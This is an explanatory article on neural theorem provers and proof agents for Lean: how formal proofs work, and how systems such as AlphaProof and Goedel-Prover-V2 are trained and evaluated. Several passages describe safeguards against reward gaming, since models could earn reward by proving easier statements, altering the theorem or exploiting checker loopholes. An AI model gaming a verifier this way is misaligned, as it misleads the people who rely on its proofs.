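# Neural theorem provers and their use in formal mathematics

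## What is a formal proof, and what does a neural prover do?

A neural theorem prover is a program that uses a neural network to write formal proofs, which are mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and it checks mechanically that each proof follows from the axioms. An ordinary proof in a journal skips whatever an expert reader can fill in, and referees sometimes miss a gap.

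Formal proofs used to take a great deal of human work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took roughly 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Now that AI can write proofs this quickly, the open practical question is how much of what neural provers write is usable by people who had no part in building the provers.

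Several proof assistants are in use. *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a long-running web page that tracks the formalization of well-known results, shows 95 formalized in HOL Light, 95 in Isabelle, 83 in Lean and 80 in Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean is still the most popular among mathematicians, and most neural provers also write their proofs in it. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft.

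Lean and other proof assistants check proofs but don't find hard ones by themselves. According to van Doorn's *The internals of Lean* (2024), the user of a proof assistant supplies a statement and a proof, which the program checks, whereas the user of an automated theorem prover supplies only a statement, and the program finds a proof or fails. A neural prover searches for a proof, and the proof assistant checks it.

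### Statements, terms and tactics

Most programming languages sort data into types. The number 3 has the type "natural number", a piece of text has another type, and the compiler rejects a program that puts one where the other belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (a piece of data) of that type. As Imperial College London's *Types and terms* explains, a true statement has exactly one term, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, and a false statement has none. For example, 2 + 2 = 5 is a valid type in Lean, but it has no terms.

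The logical connectives fit the same scheme. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a property is a pair containing the number and a proof that it has the property. To check a proof, Lean therefore only has to check that a term has its claimed type, which is a routine computation.

Writing a statement and proving it are separate steps, though mathematicians use the word "theorem" for both. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a false statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles the statement without error, but no proof of it will compile, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

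Terms for real theorems are long and unpleasant to write by hand, so people mostly use tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece. A tactic proof keeps a list of goals, each consisting of a context (the objects and facts available) and a statement still to prove. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with new goals, possibly none, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The finished term then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check. Tactics are large, complicated programs, and anyone can write new ones, but according to the Lean language reference, a bug in a tactic can cause nothing worse than a confusing error message, because the kernel checks the term whatever produced it. Users must still trust the kernel, which has had bugs too.

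### A complete example

Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Here is a version of their example with one tactic to a line:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  refine ⟨r + s, ?_⟩
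  rw [hr]
  rw [hs]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a natural number n to be even if there is some k with n = 2k. (`Prop` is Lean's name for the type of all statements.) The theorem takes two numbers, a and b, with a proof `ha` that a is even and a proof `hb` that b is even. The statement to prove comes after the last colon, and the word `by` opens the tactic proof. The goal changes as follows.

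| Tactic | Facts in the context afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `ha : IsEven a`, `hb : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha` | `hr : a = 2 * r`, `hb : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb` | `hr : a = 2 * r`, `hs : b = 2 * s` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `refine ⟨r + s, ?_⟩` | unchanged | `a + b = 2 * (r + s)` |
| `rw [hr]` | unchanged | `2 * r + b = 2 * (r + s)` |
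| `rw [hs]` | unchanged | `2 * r + 2 * s = 2 * (r + s)` |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | | none |

Each evenness proof is a pair consisting of a number and an equation, and the two `obtain` lines extract both parts. The `refine` line contains the only idea in the proof, which is to use r + s as the number that shows a + b is even. The question mark leaves the second half of the pair, the equation, as the new goal. The rest is routine. The tactic `rw` (rewrite) replaces one side of a known equation with the other, and `Nat.mul_add` is the library's distributive law, x(y + z) = xy + xz. Once both sides of the goal are identical, `rw` closes it.

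Suppose the author forgets the line `rw [hs]`. The last rewrite still runs, but the two sides no longer match, and Lean rejects the proof with a message like this:

```
error: unsolved goals
a b r : Nat
hr : a = 2 * r
s : Nat
hs : b = 2 * s
⊢ 2 * r + b = 2 * r + 2 * s
```

The symbol ⊢ marks the statement still to prove, and the line just above it contains the fact that would prove it. A person or a language model can repair the proof from this message alone. Fixing other failures requires some knowledge of the individual tactics. According to course notes from Imperial College London, `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, cannot use facts from the context. Here, it would fail right after `refine` but succeed after the rewrites of a and b.

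Some error messages are much less helpful. In a thread in the Lean Community (2024) chat archive, a beginner trying to prove that n² + n is always even got the error "is not an inductive datatype". The beginner had tried to split a fact beginning with "there is a k" into an even case and an odd case without first taking out the k.

### `sorry` and Mathlib

An author who wants to postpone a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, with a warning, and later proofs can use it. This lets the author lay out a long argument as a chain of lemmas, confirm that the chain yields the theorem, and prove the lemmas afterwards. A finished proof contains no `sorry`, and neither does anything it depends on. The dependencies need a separate check, because Lean's editor marks a theorem as proved even when an earlier lemma is incomplete. According to the Lean reference,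 the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three standard axioms. If it includes `sorryAx`, a proof is missing somewhere.

Nearly all proofs cite results from Mathlib, the community-maintained library of formal mathematics in Lean, instead of starting from the axioms. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017. In October 2026 Hales gave its size as nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. In a talk two months earlier, *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) gave figures of 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, and noted that Lean generates many of these automatically, so the counts somewhat overstate the human effort. The library had 72,847 theorems at the end of 2021, according to the Lean Community's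 *2021* review, so it has grown about fourfold in five years. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

A neural prover can cite the facts in Mathlib, but it is also limited by what the library defines. If a definition is missing, somebody has to write it before the prover can be given a statement that uses it. The Fermat proof gives an idea of how much can be missing. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in it, on top of the 8,312 in Mathlib.

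### The prover loop

Every neural prover runs a version of the same loop. The input is a formal statement, typically a Lean theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. The network writes a candidate, either a single tactic or a complete proof, and Lean runs it. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the loop ends. If Lean reports an error, the prover tries again, either from scratch or using the error message. Systems differ in how they train the network to write candidates, how they choose what to try next, and how much computation they use before stopping.

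The loop suits machine learning because of the accept-or-reject step. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, recalls that in 2024 language models wrote mathematics quickly but with many errors, while Lean proofs were slow to write but always correct once Lean accepted them. When Lean checks a model's proofs, the model can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt at a theorem succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1% and k = 500, that is over 99%. Without a checker, this would be nearly useless, because only about five of the 500 candidates would be right and a mathematician would have to read through them all to find those five. Lean rejects the 495 or so failures automatically, so they use computing time but don't mislead anyone.

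Checking a proof also takes little computation compared with searching for one. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public comparison of independent checkers, the fastest checker goes through all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. No human has to judge the result, so developers can use it as a training signal on as many problems as they can state.

More attempts do not help if p is zero, which happens when the theorem needs an idea that the model never produces. We also learn very little from a failed search, because the statement may be false, like the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, or true but hard to prove. And the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement that the prover received, so it accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement, which can mislead people.

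### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

News reports often say that an AI "proved a theorem in Lean", which can describe quite different achievements.

The loop describes the task of proving a formal statement that someone else has written in Lean. The statement may be an old, easy result or an open problem. Either way, the prover does not choose the definitions, and success is easy to judge.

Formalizing a known proof means translating a text that mathematicians already accept, including its definitions and the statement of the theorem, into a formal language. Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere packing problem in dimension 8 in 2016, and other mathematicians soon accepted her proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that began in March 2024 to formalize her proof in Lean. The project reached a complete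 formal proof in February 2026, after Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., did the final stages. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, the difficulty lay in turning every step of the reasoning into a logical language that software can check. When a machine does this translation, it is usually called autoformalization.

Finding a new proof means settling a question that nobody had settled, and the proof need not be written in Lean. Fewer than half of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code. Some new proofs are released in formal form. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude. The proof fills 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code.

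One system may do all of these tasks. *Statopia* (Yao, 2026) presents a prover for statistics that follows a written proof when there is one and otherwise develops the argument from the statement. Each task still needs separate evidence, because a high score on statements that other people wrote does not show that a system can write sound definitions, and a huge formalization does not show that it can produce a new idea.

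### What counts as production use

Production use means routine use by people who did not build the tool. Neural provers have three forms of production use, which place very different demands on the code.

Some users want to check a result once. Taylor, for example, uses autoformalization to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. The Lean code can be ugly, slow and ten times too long, since it only has to provide evidence for the result and nobody will build on it. According to Tao (2026) in *Palomar*, a collection of Lean code supports a claimed result only if the proofs pass the checker and contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and the formal statements match the informal ones in meaning.

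Others want a prover they can call as a command inside a proof assistant while they work. The user is at some intermediate goal, which may involve definitions written that morning, and wants the next step filled in. The tool has to answer within seconds or at most minutes, at a price people will pay many times a day, and it has to handle goals that no benchmark contains. Frequent failures are acceptable if they happen quickly.

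The most demanding use is contributing code to a maintained library. When Mathlib's maintainers merge new code, they commit to keeping it working through every later change to Lean and the rest of the library. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* therefore calls zero `sorry`s "a starting point, not an end point", and reviewers look at much more than correctness. They would reject the evenness proof above, even though Lean accepts it, because it defines "even" itself when Mathlib already has both a definition and the theorem.

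## How is a neural network trained to prove theorems?

A specialized prover is a neural prover whose model was trained specifically to write formal proofs. The model usually starts as an ordinary language model, a network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes text by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to imitate Lean code and human proofs. Once it can write valid Lean, they have it attempt many theorems, check the attempts with Lean, and adjust the network to make proofs like the accepted ones more probable. Provers differ first of all in how much the network writes before Lean runs it.

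### Predicting one tactic at a time

In the older design, the network reads the current context and goal, as Lean displays them, and writes a single tactic as the next step. The first training examples come from human proofs. The evenness proof in the previous section yields six, one for each tactic. In one, the input is the goal `IsEven (a + b)` with r and s already extracted, and the correct output is `refine ⟨r + s, ?_⟩`. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) worked this way in Metamath, an older and much simpler proof language. Later projects brought the method to Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

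A single guess at a tactic is often wrong, so the prover tries several at each goal and searches the resulting tree. A tactic that starts a proof by induction, for example, replaces the goal with two new goals, a base case and an inductive step. The prover must prove both, but it needs only one working tactic for each. It can usually work on the two goals separately, so it can search them in parallel and spend more time on the harder one. HyperTree Proof Search, which researchers at Meta published in 2022, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for olympiad problems, both search trees of this kind.

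Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt this design with open code and data, following AlphaProof's search closely. The search repeats three phases:

1. Starting from the theorem, the program walks down the tree to a goal that looks promising.
2. The network proposes tactics for that goal. Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards any that raise an error.
3. The network also estimates how far each new goal is from a finished proof. This second output is called the critic, and the program uses its estimates to revise the scores of everything higher up the tree.

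The critic learns from the depth of finished proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into two subgoals that take five steps each, the proof has a depth of six, whereas the same eleven steps in sequence would have a depth of eleven. Training therefore favours proofs that split a problem into independent parts.

Much of the search is wasted on repeated or circular tactics. In a representative run, Kripner and Straka found that 32% of goals had fewer options than intended because the network proposed the same tactic more than once. They also found that 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path, for example by reversing an earlier rewrite. Their program discards circular tactics and limits how many proposals can begin with the same token. The limit alone raised the score on validation problems by 2 percentage points when the search budget was small.

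### Writing the whole proof at once

The best-known open provers of 2025 mostly dropped tree search. The model reasons at length about the theorem in ordinary language and then writes a whole proof, which Lean checks only at the end.

When a model writes a whole proof at once, a single wrong tactic makes the attempt fail. If a proof needs 20 tactics and the model gets each one right with probability 90%, independently of the others, the whole proof compiles only 12% of the time. Under the same assumption, a prover that tried four tactics at every goal would almost never get stuck on an error. The whole-proof model also has to predict the goals left after each tactic, whereas a step-by-step prover can get them from Lean. But the example leaves out one advantage of writing the whole proof at once. A valid tactic can still lead nowhere, and a model that has planned the argument is less likely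 to choose such a tactic.

Whole proofs are also more convenient, because any strong language model can write one without adaptation, while a tree search needs specially structured training data and a tight connection to Lean. NanoProof solves 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate problems, within 16 attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a whole-proof model, solves 88.1% within 32. This comparison doesn't settle which design is better, because Goedel-Prover-V2 builds on a large pretrained model and NanoProof is a small network trained from scratch. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with a small model can compete with a large general model at equal compute. Researchers also disagree about which kind of search to use. The paper on BFS-Prover, another step-by-step system, argues that with a large pretrained model and no critic,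 expanding the most promising state first can beat the more elaborate search described above.

### Where the training statements come from

Lean can check as many proofs as a model can write, but the model needs statements to attempt. Human-written proofs are scarce. Kripner and Straka extracted 92,927 structured proofs from Mathlib, enough to teach a network Lean but very few by the standards of machine learning. Most of the practice material is therefore machine-generated.

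One source of training problems is autoformalization, the translation into formal language of the many exercises and competition problems written in ordinary language. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a separate network translated about a million such problems for AlphaProof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the resulting training set contained 80 million formal problems, or about 80 for every informal one.

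Mistranslations do less harm in training than they would in a published theorem. A mistranslated statement that is still true gives the model a different theorem to practise on. AlphaProof can also learn from a false one, because it tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. The worst mistranslations are probably those that make a statement trivial, since proving it uses computing time and teaches the model very little.

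*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives unusually complete figures for a pipeline of this kind. One model translates each problem into Lean. To check the translation, the pipeline translates it back into English and compares the result with the original. Goedel-Prover-V2 then makes two attempts at a proof, and Lean checks whether either is valid. The pipeline produced valid proofs for 28.1% of 852,641 formal statements. Among the failures, 30% involved a tactic that could not do what the proof needed, and about 11% involved unknown names, typically of theorems the model had invented.

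The team also had language models write simpler versions of 258,648 problems whose proofs had failed, each aimed at the step that had gone wrong. Removing near-duplicates left 331,069 simpler problems, 79.2% of which got a valid proof. Variants of hard competition problems, with four attempts at each, brought the total to roughly 800,000 verified proofs.

To expand the training data further, a model wrote five variants of each verified statement: a simplification, a generalization, a related lemma, an isolated proof step and a reformulation. For instance, a generalization of the theorem that two even numbers have an even sum might cover any finite list of even numbers. The prover then wrote one proof for each variant. Running all the proofs through Lean would have taken too much computation, so Leang and colleagues kept them without checking them. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of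 2,000, so about one in eight of these training proofs is wrong. That is tolerable because Lean still checks everything the finished prover writes.

### Expert iteration

Expert iteration is the simplest way to use a set of statements to improve a prover. The current model makes many attempts to prove each statement, Lean checks them, and the developers retrain the model on the accepted proofs. They then repeat the process with the new model.

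To see why this can work, suppose the model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Retraining on that proof and thousands like it might raise the success rate to 10%. It might also raise the success rate on a harder theorem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so the model could prove that theorem in the next round. The model produces its own training data, and no human has to write a proof of the harder theorem.

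NanoProof's version of the loop cleans up proofs before reusing them. Proofs found by search often contain unnecessary steps, so the program tests whether a proof still works without each one. In one run it could shorten 59% of the proofs longer than a single tactic. It also renames variables and shuffles facts so that the network doesn't depend on such details. Human proofs are mixed in to keep training stable.

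Plain expert iteration discards failed attempts, although they contain information about which steps don't work. Easy theorems also have too much influence on training unless the developers intervene, because these theorems produce most of the accepted proofs.

### Reinforcement learning from the checker

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, describes the reward for a prover as 1 if the proof is correct and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model this way, using Lean to check its proofs.

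A raw reward of 1 doesn't say how surprising a success was. A common remedy, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is to make several attempts at the same theorem and compare each with the group. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed:

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.
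- Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73.
- Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58.

Training then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers that of every token in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers. In general, if a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets the number √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

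| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none occurred |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect. Some systems use −1 instead of 0 as the reward for a failure, but with this normalization it makes no difference. The method is crude because every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful proof contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour as well.

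The training objective limits each update so that a few lucky attempts don't distort the model. Let r be the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, and A the advantage. The objective for that token is the smaller of rA and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where "clip" forces r into the given range. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1.73, making the token more than 20% more likely doesn't increase the objective any further. After the update, the model makes new attempts and the calculation starts again.

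In the first and last rows of the table, all eight rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the theorem has no effect on the model. This is the main practical difficulty of the method. If the model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 8% of the time, and the computation for the other groups is wasted. At a success rate of 25%, about 90% of groups contain both a success and a failure. As the model improves, theorems that used to be informative become too easy, so developers have to keep changing which theorems they use.

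Leang and colleagues have the prover attempt each problem eight times and train it only on problems it proves between one and five times. NanoProof adjusts its selection continuously. After some initial attempts, it picks a theorem less often if the prover has never proved it or has recently proved it several times in a row. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a filter applied before reinforcement learning begins. The filter removes problems that the starting model proves more than three times in a set of trial runs and problems that it can't prove with any prompt. If the model proves a problem only when shown a summary of its earlier failures, the problem stays in, and the model has to learn to prove it without the summary.

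Reports differ on how much reinforcement learning adds. Seed-Prover 1.5's success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90% in a little over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and its attempts shortened from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Leang and colleagues saw only modest gains for Pythagoras-Prover, which they attribute to the quality of the proofs it had earlier been trained to imitate. I find this explanation plausible but incomplete.

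 Many of those proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, so imitating them probably passed on some of the benefit.

Training also amplifies any flaw in the check, because an incorrect attempt that passes earns the same reward as a real proof. For Pythagoras-Prover, a proof must therefore compile and match the statement the model was given, since the model could otherwise earn rewards by proving something easier. Kripner and Straka found that the interface between their program and Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs. They fixed this and now recheck every proof as a standalone file.

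### What the main systems added

AlphaProof's most distinctive addition was to continue training on the test problem itself. When every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no successful proof to learn from. AlphaProof therefore generates many variants of the problem, some of them easier, and trains on them until it can prove the original. In the Lean Community chat archive, Jason Rute relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the system might first try a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

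At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing DeepMind's score to 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench, a collection of more than 600 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, using about 500 days on one of Google's AI chips per problem.

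DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) breaks a theorem into subgoals. Lecture slides from Harvard describe the procedure: a large reasoning model writes a Lean skeleton with `sorry` in the gaps, and a smaller prover with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) fills each gap. For the theorem that n² + n is always even, a skeleton could look like this:

```lean
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n ^ 2 + n = 2 * k := by
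  have h1 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : ∃ k, n * (n + 1) = 2 * k := by sorry
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

Lean accepts this outline provisionally, which leaves `h1` and `h2` to prove. The first is routine algebra, and the second needs a short induction or a split into cases. Each is easier than the whole theorem, so the small prover succeeds more often, and the training set gains proofs that no single attempt would have produced. The method allows much longer proofs, such as one of about 280 lines for a 1992 IMO problem.

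Kimina-Prover, which also came out in 2025, uses no external search and relies instead on long reasoning inside the model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that it emphasizes keeping the informal reasoning and the formal proof aligned. Its 70-billion-parameter version solved 87.7% of the MiniF2F test problems within 1,024 attempts. It reached 92.2% with test-time reinforcement learning, which adapts the model to the particular problem it is solving.

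Goedel-Prover-V2 (August 2025) added self-correction. When Lean rejects a proof, the model uses the error messages to revise it. Within 32 attempts per problem, self-correction raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.1% to 90.4% on MiniF2F and from 43 to 57 solved problems on PutnamBench.

The extra versions take a lot of compute because the model has to reread the earlier proof and its errors. Leang and colleagues estimate the compute needed to write a tokens after a context of m tokens as ma + a(a + 1)/2, which adds up the earlier tokens the model has to take into account for each new one. By this measure, a Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt with three successive versions takes about 1.06 billion units, roughly six times the 0.18 billion for a single fresh attempt by Pythagoras-Prover, so comparing models by number of attempts can be misleading. With about equal total compute, Pythagoras-Prover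 solved 88 PutnamBench problems using fresh attempts, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 using self-correction. This is only weak evidence against self-correction, because the two models differ in other ways too.

Aristotle, which Harmonic described in October 2025, combines a step-by-step search in Lean with a model that drafts lemmas in ordinary language and then formalizes them. The lemmas supply the plan that a search over single tactics lacks. Harmonic reported solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem of Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the problem the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature, although the people involved also used GPT-5.2 Pro.

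Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) was trained to use tools while writing a proof. Its developers argue that step-by-step provers call Lean too often and whole-proof provers too rarely. Their model submits one lemma at a time, keeps the lemmas that Lean accepts, and can also search Mathlib or run Python code. Reinforcement learning rewards only the finished proof, so the model has to learn when to use each tool without being rewarded for the tool use itself. After training, it made about ten library searches per attempt on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems, but only one or two on Putnam problems, which depend less on knowing the library. It solved 57 of the 100 FATE-H problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 2.

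A second model in the system turns informal proofs into Lean skeletons. Its reward can't come from Lean alone, because Lean would accept a skeleton with a false lemma, or one whose only lemma is the theorem itself. The developers give a reward of +1 only if the skeleton compiles, contains at least three lemmas, and gets a quality score of at least 0.7 from a language model. A single false lemma leads to rejection. With the skeletons and informal proofs, the full system solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems, compared with 359 for the tool-using prover alone.

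### Specialized models in 2026

Since then, open specialized models have become much smaller for a given level of performance, though very large ones still appear, such as the 560-billion-parameter model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). The scores below date from each system's release or from the comparison by Leang and colleagues. A dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure.

| System | Released | Parameters | MiniF2F test, 32 attempts | PutnamBench |
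|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 47 of 672 (1,024 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, self-correcting | August 2025 | 32 billion | 90.4% | 86 of 672 (184 attempts) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | — | — | 580 of 660 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, small | June 2026 | 4 billion | 86.1% | — |
| Pythagoras-Prover, large | June 2026 | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93 of 672 (2,048 attempts) |
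| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 119 billion, 6.5 billion active | — | 587 of 672 |

The small Pythagoras-Prover beats DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on MiniF2F with about 1/167 of the parameters. A model of that size fits on a single ordinary graphics card, so a university group can run it without renting a cluster. It owes part of its strength to training on proofs found by a model eight times its size. Published figures for training compute also tend to leave out the computation used to train the general language model on which a prover is built. For several provers built on the Qwen2.5 models, Kripner and Straka estimate this omitted computation at around 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

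Leang and colleagues also tried to generate proofs faster with a diffusion model, which starts with whole tactics blanked out and fills in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. It produced text 2.58 times as fast as the ordinary model of the same size, but solved only 63.3% of the MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary model.

Leanstral 1.5 instead saves computation by using only four of its 128 sub-networks for each token. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* lists 119 billion parameters, but only 6.5 billion are active at a time. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports 587 solved PutnamBench problems, more than six times as many as the large Pythagoras-Prover. The main difference is probably that Leanstral acts as an agent that edits code and responds to Lean's feedback, whereas Pythagoras-Prover writes every proof attempt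 from scratch without feedback.

It is unclear how much specialized training still contributes once a model can work with Lean interactively. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model, in a simple loop with Lean. It solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem. With a spending limit of $14.35 per problem, it also solved 43 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Leanstral 1.5 had solved 34.

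## How do proof agents built on general-purpose models work?

A proof agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with Lean. The model can plan a proof, search Mathlib, run its code and revise it until Lean accepts the proof. Developers call the rest of the agent the scaffold, or harness.

General-purpose models are bad at writing Lean proofs without an agent. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and it solved none. The specialized model Goedel-Prover-V2 also solved none in 128 attempts. Gemini solved all 12 within two runs when the team put it in their agent, LEAP.

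More attempts wouldn't have helped much. The team also wrote Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-style problems with a Basic and an Advanced half of 30 problems each. On the Basic half, 4.6% of Gemini's single attempts succeeded. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved only six, though it would have solved nearly all 30 if every problem had that success rate. Its success rate was therefore about 23% on those six problems and zero on the other 24.

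The main obstacle for general-purpose models was writing formal proofs, rather than mathematical ability. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites human graders' finding that general models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary language, when the best public specialized provers had formal proofs for 13%. From late 2025, agents began to close this gap by letting general models correct their Lean errors step by step. The models were also getting better at Lean.

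### The parts of an agent

Most agents first have the model write an informal proof, in ordinary mathematical language. An informal proof isn't enough by itself. When Kung's team gave Gemini a correct one and asked for a Lean version, it solved only six of the 30 Basic problems in 128 attempts. The informal proof probably helps mostly by showing where to split the theorem into lemmas.

The model then writes a Lean skeleton with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, like the one for n² + n in the previous section. Lean would accept false or useless lemmas at this stage, so many agents ask a language model to review them. Hilbert's reviewer often finds lemmas that lack a necessary condition, or that are wrong because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

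LEAP's reviewer also rejects lemmas that don't simplify the problem. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on a hard Putnam problem that it had solved within two runs with it. In one failure, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them again, which produced a lemma identical to the original goal. The test covers only one problem, but it shows how an agent can waste its whole budget on code that Lean accepts.

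Library search helps the model find the exact names of theorems in Mathlib. The model describes what it needs in ordinary language, and a search engine returns theorems with similar descriptions. In Hilbert, the model writes five queries, gets five results for each, and keeps the relevant ones. Search raised Hilbert's score on MiniF2F from 97.9% to 99.2%. Its larger benefit was reducing the general model's average use from 4.0 million tokens to 2.3 million on problems that needed splitting.

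Next, the agent runs Lean and gives the model the error messages and unproved goals. Some agents also report the goal at each `sorry`, so the model can leave a gap on purpose to see what remains to be proved there. Once the code compiles, the agent has to check that the model hasn't changed the theorem or exploited a loophole. For example, the tactic `apply?`, which suggests lemmas, can leave a proof incomplete even though the file compiles.

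General models seem to be better than specialized ones at using error messages to repair proofs. Kung's team allowed one initial attempt and up to 20 revisions per problem. Gemini solved 11 of the 30 Basic problems this way, compared with six from 128 fresh attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved two with revisions and three with fresh attempts. That difference is too small to show that revisions hurt it, and the model had gained slightly from self-correction on MiniF2F, but it clearly benefited less than Gemini did.

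The last part of an agent controls what the model's prompt contains. Failed code and old error messages accumulate over a long attempt. Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) point out in *MerLean-Prover* that models recall details less reliably from long inputs and follow instructions less reliably when there are many of them. Their agent stores the proof plan outside the prompt and gives the model a single job in each call. Other agents have the model keep short notes on what has failed.

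Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* that long histories also cost money, because each tool call is a separate request that carries the whole conversation as input. Editing a file also shifts its line numbers, so the model has to keep finding its place. Their Isabelle agent instead lets the model edit a tree of proof steps, with the current goal attached to each step. On problems that both this agent and Amazon's Isabelle agent solved, Amazon's cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much.

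### One theorem from failure to proof

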